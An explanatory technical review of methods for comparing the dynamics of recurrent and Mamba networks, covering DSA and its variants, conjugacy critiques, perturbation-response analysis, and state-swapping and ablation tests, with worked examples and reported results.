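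*Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that DSA's delays must be long enough to capture nonlinear dynamics, which makes them hard to tune. Ostrow and colleagues used 75 delays and 100 coordinates for the memory networks, and 100 delays and 50 coordinates for the noisy systems. They recommend choosing the settings by how well the matrix A predicts the data. If the matrix for either task predicts poorly, there is little reason to trust the distance.

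### A test against CKA and Procrustes

In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) compared DSA with CKA and Procrustes. They began with sections of a Lorenz attractor, the looping path of a chaotic system. In 1,400 comparisons, they added different noise to two copies of the same section, then reduced the noise in three steps. The underlying dynamics stayed the same, so a good measure should hardly have changed. In another 8,400 comparisons, they mixed a second section into one copy and gradually reduced both the mixture and the noise. They expected dissimilarity to fall linearly.

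| Measure | Change in score as noise fell | Fit to a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 0.017 | 0.99 |
| CKA | 0.045 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes | 0.039 | 0.97 |

Guilhot and colleagues call DSA's advantage here "very slight". The change in the first column may be small partly because DSA's scores covered a narrower range, staying further from zero than the other scores even when the systems were most alike.

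A second experiment used recurrent networks whose main task was to compare two stimuli, wait, and choose the weaker one. This task combined simpler tasks that the researchers could teach separately. Driscoll and colleagues had found that networks reuse dynamics from simpler tasks, so the researchers could predict which training schedules should produce similar dynamics. They trained 72 networks per condition, each with different settings.

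| Schedule | Training on simpler tasks | Weights trained on the main task |
|---|---|---|
| Main task only | None | All |
| Full pretraining | All | Input weights only |
| Full pretraining, unfrozen | All | All |
| Partial pretraining | Some | Input weights only |
| Main task, frozen | None | Input weights only |
| Untrained | None | None |

The researchers measured how far each network was from a network with the same settings that had learned only the main task. They expected untrained networks to be the farthest, followed by those with partial pretraining and then those with full pretraining. Only DSA reproduced this order. It also did not separate the two kinds of full pretraining, as the researchers had predicted.

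The researchers also compared differences in DSA with differences in accuracy at six stages of training, which gave 3,456 pairs. Networks with more similar dynamics tended to have more similar accuracy, but the relationship explained only 12% of the variance. CKA and Procrustes did not show the expected relationship. The result supports DSA as a measure of broad differences in training, but DSA did not distinguish different amounts of partial overlap. Two networks can also have the same accuracy but solve the task differently.

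Guilhot and colleagues then trained 64 Mamba networks per condition. Mamba is a newer architecture that also carries a state from step to step. Most trained groups had dynamics about as close to the reference networks as the untrained group did. The exception was the group that could learn the main task only through its input weights. They suggest that Mamba may solve such simple tasks by learning to read out a state whose dynamics hardly change, and they call this finding exploratory. Shared inputs could also have made the trained and untrained networks look alike, as Fakharian and colleagues' later study of plain, LSTM and GRU networks suggests.

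### Separating recurrence from input

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, developed a version that estimates the effect of the inputs separately. It fits

x_(t+1) = Ax_t + Bu_t

where u_t is the input, A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B describes how the input changes it. An input at one step contributes Bu to the next state, then ABu, then A²Bu. InputDSA collects these effects in a table

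K = (B, AB, A²B, …)

and finds the rotation that best aligns the tables of two systems. It then uses the same rotation to compare A and B separately.

The one-unit network shows why both scores are useful. The table compares two altered networks with one that has λ = 1 and responds fully to its input. All distances are squared, and the combined distance covers three steps.

| Change | Effect of one input over three steps | Combined distance | Distance in A | Distance in B |
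|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster forgetting (λ = 0.5) | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half the response to input | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The combined distances are similar, but the separate distances identify the change. In a task-switching network, they could indicate whether the cue mainly alters how the network takes in the stimulus or how it processes the stimulus afterwards.

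Huang and colleagues tested this on simulated 20-unit networks, recording only two units. They built four systems from two versions of A and two of B, then scored how well the distances grouped systems with the same A or the same B, where 1 is the best possible score. For A, ordinary DSA scored 0.60 and InputDSA scored 0.94. For B, InputDSA scored 0.83 and a simpler method of fitting the same equation scored 0.19. The simpler method does not account for inputs that reach the recorded units later through unrecorded ones.

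Among 15 networks trained to find the source of a simulated odour, the five best responded to their inputs in more similar ways than the five worst did, but the two groups' recurrent dynamics did not differ significantly.

The method assumes that inputs add to the state, but a task cue often changes how strongly units respond to everything else. A researcher can avoid this problem by fitting A and B separately under each cue, with only the stimulus as u_t. The cue's effects then appear as differences between the fits. The stimulus must also vary enough to identify B, and a line that appears once and vanishes provides less information than a fluctuating input. If the input closely follows the network's state, the method may be unable to separate their effects.

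The more sophisticated fitting procedure can also fail. In *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, Mai and Clarke (2026) applied it to networks with fixed recurrent weights and obtained combined distances above one million. They returned to the simpler procedure, which produced stable results and was a reasonable choice because they had recorded the networks' complete states.

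### Speed and the meaning of a match

DSA can be slow when there are many systems to compare. Fifty networks with 15 tasks each give 750 systems and 280,875 pairs. At 30 seconds per comparison, the shortest time that Ostrow and colleagues report, comparing every pair would take more than three months on one processor.

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduced fastDSA, which made the calculation about 15 times faster. It chooses the number of coordinates automatically, by discarding those too weak to distinguish from noise, and offers three faster ways to search for the best rotation. In a test with pairs of matrices that were rotated copies of each other, two of the search methods became less accurate as the matrices grew, while the third became more accurate, so the choice of search method matters for large networks.

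fastDSA still searches for a rotation, and Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, object to that search itself. DSA aims to detect conjugacy. Two systems f and g are conjugate if some relabelling φ of the states turns one into the other:

φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

Two systems are conjugate if we can relabel the states of one as states of the other, continuously in both directions, and get the same result whether we relabel before or after an update. Conjugacy is one meaning of "the same dynamics in different coordinates".

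Suppose one system halves its state at every step, so f(x) = 0.5x. If we relabel each state as y = x³, the rule becomes g(y) = 0.125y. The two systems are conjugate, but the first DSA formula gives a distance of 0.375 between them, because the only rotations and reflections in one dimension are multiplication by 1 or −1, which leave both rules unchanged.

A rotation can also match systems that are not conjugate. One of Godara and colleagues' examples uses infinite sequences that shift by one place at each step. After n steps, 2ⁿ states return to their starting point if the sequences use two symbols, and 3ⁿ if they use three, so no relabelling of states can match the two systems. Yet the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation can match their full, infinite linear descriptions. Therefore, neither a small distance nor a large one is enough to tell whether two systems have the same dynamics.

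Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), considers only transformations that relabelling the states could produce. They tested it on ten versions of the logistic map, a simple equation that can settle down or behave chaotically. They then relabelled the states of one copy of each system, which should have preserved the pattern of distances among the ten. As the relabelling became stronger, the correlation between the old and new distances stayed near 1 for CSA but fell below 0.5 for DSA.

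In every test, however, the researchers gave CSA a family of relabellings that included the correct one. Nobody would normally know such a family for a trained network. The experiments are good evidence of a flaw in DSA as a test of conjugacy, but weaker evidence that CSA is ready to replace it. DSA still works under some nonlinear changes. When Ostrow and colleagues distorted a ring of stable states without breaking it, the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12.

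Conjugacy may also be the wrong standard for some questions. A system that multiplies its state by 0.5 at each step is conjugate to one that multiplies its state by 0.125, but the second loses a memory to background noise much sooner. A researcher who wants to know how long a network can remember something may prefer a measure that distinguishes the two systems.

Chen and colleagues' method, DFORM, avoids the linear approximation by training a neural network to find a nonlinear relabelling that matches the directions in which two systems move from each state. It needs the systems' equations, which researchers have for an artificial network. By default it ignores speed, so it would treat a slow and a fast rotation around the same circle as equivalent. A poor match could mean only that training failed to find the right relabelling.

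### Following a perturbation

Instead of comparing whole sets of rules, researchers can ask where the effects of a small disturbance go. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, begins with two linear networks that show why activity may not answer this question. With numbers chosen for illustration, both follow

x_(t+1) = 0.9x_t + cy_t

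y_(t+1) = 0.8y_t

where c is 0 in one network and 0.5 in the other. If both start at x = 1 and y = 0, then y stays at zero and x follows the same path in each. The networks also have the same eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.8, which describe how quickly their activity decays along particular directions. But if we add 1 to y, x doesn't change in the first network. In the second, x becomes 0.5 higher after one step, 0.85 higher after two and 1.31 higher after five.

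RSA would find no difference in the original recordings. DSA couldn't detect one from that path either, because y never varies. More varied starting states would solve this problem for DSA, but an intervention on y tests the connection directly.

For a nonlinear network, the analysis calculates the matrix J_t, which gives the change in the next state for a tiny change in the current one. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect at step t of a disturbance at an earlier step s:

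P_(t,s) = J_(t−1)J_(t−2) … J_s

In a tanh network, J_t = D_t U, where U holds the recurrent weights and D_t contains the cue-dependent slopes of the units' activation functions.

Hazelden applied this method to a 256-unit network trained on Driscoll and colleagues' 15 tasks. He summarised the response to perturbations in each period of each task, then computed the cosine similarity between summaries. He used the area under the curve (AUC) over 1,106 pairs to test whether the similarities recovered known relations among the tasks. The AUC is the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one.

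| Measure | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation response, 16 trials | 0.932 | 0.795 |
| Perturbation response, 8 trials | 0.920 | 0.765 |
| Task variance | 0.941 | 0.812 |
| Covariance of hidden states | 0.852 | 0.591 |
| Strength of local amplification | 0.785 | 0.573 |

The paper reports the last three measures as part of the eight-trial comparison, so they should be compared with 0.920, not 0.932. Perturbation response did better than hidden-state covariance, but task variance, a simpler measure that uses only activity, did slightly better than both. Task variance may have had an advantage because the known relations came from earlier work on the same tasks that had used a similar variance measure.

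The AUCs of the best two measures, perturbation response and task variance, also differ by only 0.021, which is close to the variation between samples. When Hazelden divided the data into two separate sets of 16 trials, perturbation response gave AUCs of 0.936 and 0.920, a difference of 0.016. The main comparison used only one network, so we don't know whether the ranking would hold for other seeds.

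Much of the AUC came from timing. Shuffling the task labels while keeping the periods in place still gave an average of 0.812, far above the usual chance level of 0.5. The AUC with unshuffled labels was significantly higher, at 0.920, so timing did not explain all of the similarity.

The method was more informative about when the effects of a disturbance appear. After training, the long-range share of the response to disturbances was 1.7% in a task that required an immediate response and 35.3% in a task that required the network to remember a direction. Both shares were about 0.05% before training. We would expect this difference if the memory task needs information to persist across a delay. An RDM at one time step would not reveal it.

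Perturbation responses also distinguished two tasks that involved remembering a category. One task required a response when two stimuli matched, and the other required one when they didn't. The perturbation responses in the two tasks were nearly identical in overall strength but differed substantially in direction.

The analysis assumes that disturbances are small enough for a linear approximation. A larger disturbance might push the state across a decision boundary, with effects the matrices don't predict. The summaries also discard detail. Similar perturbation responses went with similar training gradients, but this relationship did not remain distinct after controlling for task variance. Hazelden therefore does not claim that the measure predicts whether learning one task will help or harm another.

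### Swapping states and removing components

The most direct way to test whether a correlation drop matters to the task is to change the hidden state and check the network's answers. A researcher can present the same line under the memory cue and the category cue, pause both runs at the same step, copy the memory-task state into the category-task run, and let that run continue under the category cue. If the answers stay correct, the category task did not depend on the difference between the two states at that step. If they become wrong, the task depended on at least part of that difference.

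Two earlier examples from the eight-unit network give opposite results. In both, the state in task A is a u + b v and the correct output in task B is feature a.

| State in task B | Readout | Pattern correlation | RDM correlation | Output before swap | Output after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a u + b v + 2ab w | u | 0.58 | −1 | 2a | 2a |
| a w + b z | v + w | 0 | 1 | 2a | 2b |

In the first case, the swap has no effect on the output, although the RDMs are perfectly negatively correlated. In the second, the RDMs are identical, but the network outputs the wrong feature, so it is correct only when a and b are equal. The size of a drop in RDM correlation therefore doesn't predict the effect of a swap. These outputs are from the same step as the swap. If the swap is made earlier, the network has to run until it responds, because an unused component may affect later states.

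Researchers can also swap only part of the state. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the chosen subspace, the new state is

h_new = h_B + QQᵀ(h_A − h_B)

This intervention replaces task B's activity in that subspace with task A's and leaves the rest unchanged. The test is more informative if the two runs use different stimuli. Suppose the cue adds a constant signal, so that the state in task B is a u + b v + 2w, and the readout is u. Replacing the activity along u with activity from a task A trial where a has the opposite sign reverses the output, so the readout uses the same code for that feature in both tasks. If task B had moved the features to w and z, with v + w as the readout, the same replacement would not change the output.

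A researcher can test a component that appears in only one task by removing it. Setting the component to zero tests whether the network needs any of it, including a constant task signal. Replacing it with its average over inputs keeps the constant signal and tests whether the network needs the component to vary across inputs. Removing the component at one time step may have no lasting effect, because the cue stays on and can restore it. Saha and colleagues avoided this by removing a component at every time step.

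These tests need controls because a swap can create a state that the network would never reach by itself, and the network might then fail even if the swapped component carried nothing useful. One control moves the state by the same distance in a random subspace of the same dimension. Another swaps the component between two trials with the same stimulus and task.

Correct answers after removing a component do not prove that it is irrelevant, because another component may be able to replace it. If the state is a u + a w and the readout is u + w, the output is 4a. Removing either component leaves 2a, which still has the right sign for every input, while removing both leaves zero.

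The same logic applies to other parts of a network. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 43 memory and decision tasks, using either photographs or simple codes for the objects in them as inputs. Networks trained on photographs matched human responses better. The researchers then froze the recurrent weights of the networks trained on codes and gave them inputs from photographs. These networks matched human responses about as well as those trained on photographs, and the DSA distances between the two groups were within the normal range between seeds. The inputs therefore explained most of the difference. However, each trial had only six time steps, which limits what DSA can estimate.

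An intervention is more convincing if a model predicts its effect beforehand. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, used a much smaller circuit, in which a few task variables influence one another, to describe the activity of a large recurrent network. They studied networks that had to use a different kind of sensory evidence in each of two contexts. The fitted circuits suggested that the representation of the context inhibits responses to the irrelevant evidence. When they altered the large networks' connections in patterns chosen using the circuit model, behaviour changed as the model had predicted.

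For example, a researcher can change the influence of direction q_j on direction q_i by subtracting a small multiple of q_i q_jᵀ from the recurrent weights. If q_j represents the context and q_i the irrelevant evidence, this can weaken or strengthen the context's inhibition of the irrelevant evidence, depending on the sign of the multiple. With less inhibition, the irrelevant evidence should influence more decisions.

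This kind of inhibition would also lower the RDM correlation between contexts, because each context would compress a different feature. The intervention adds evidence that a particular interaction causes the compression and affects the network's choices. But the approach assumes that a few variables capture the important interactions, so it could miss a mechanism that uses weak activity spread across many dimensions. Successful predictions for some connections also do not show that the rest of the circuit is correct.
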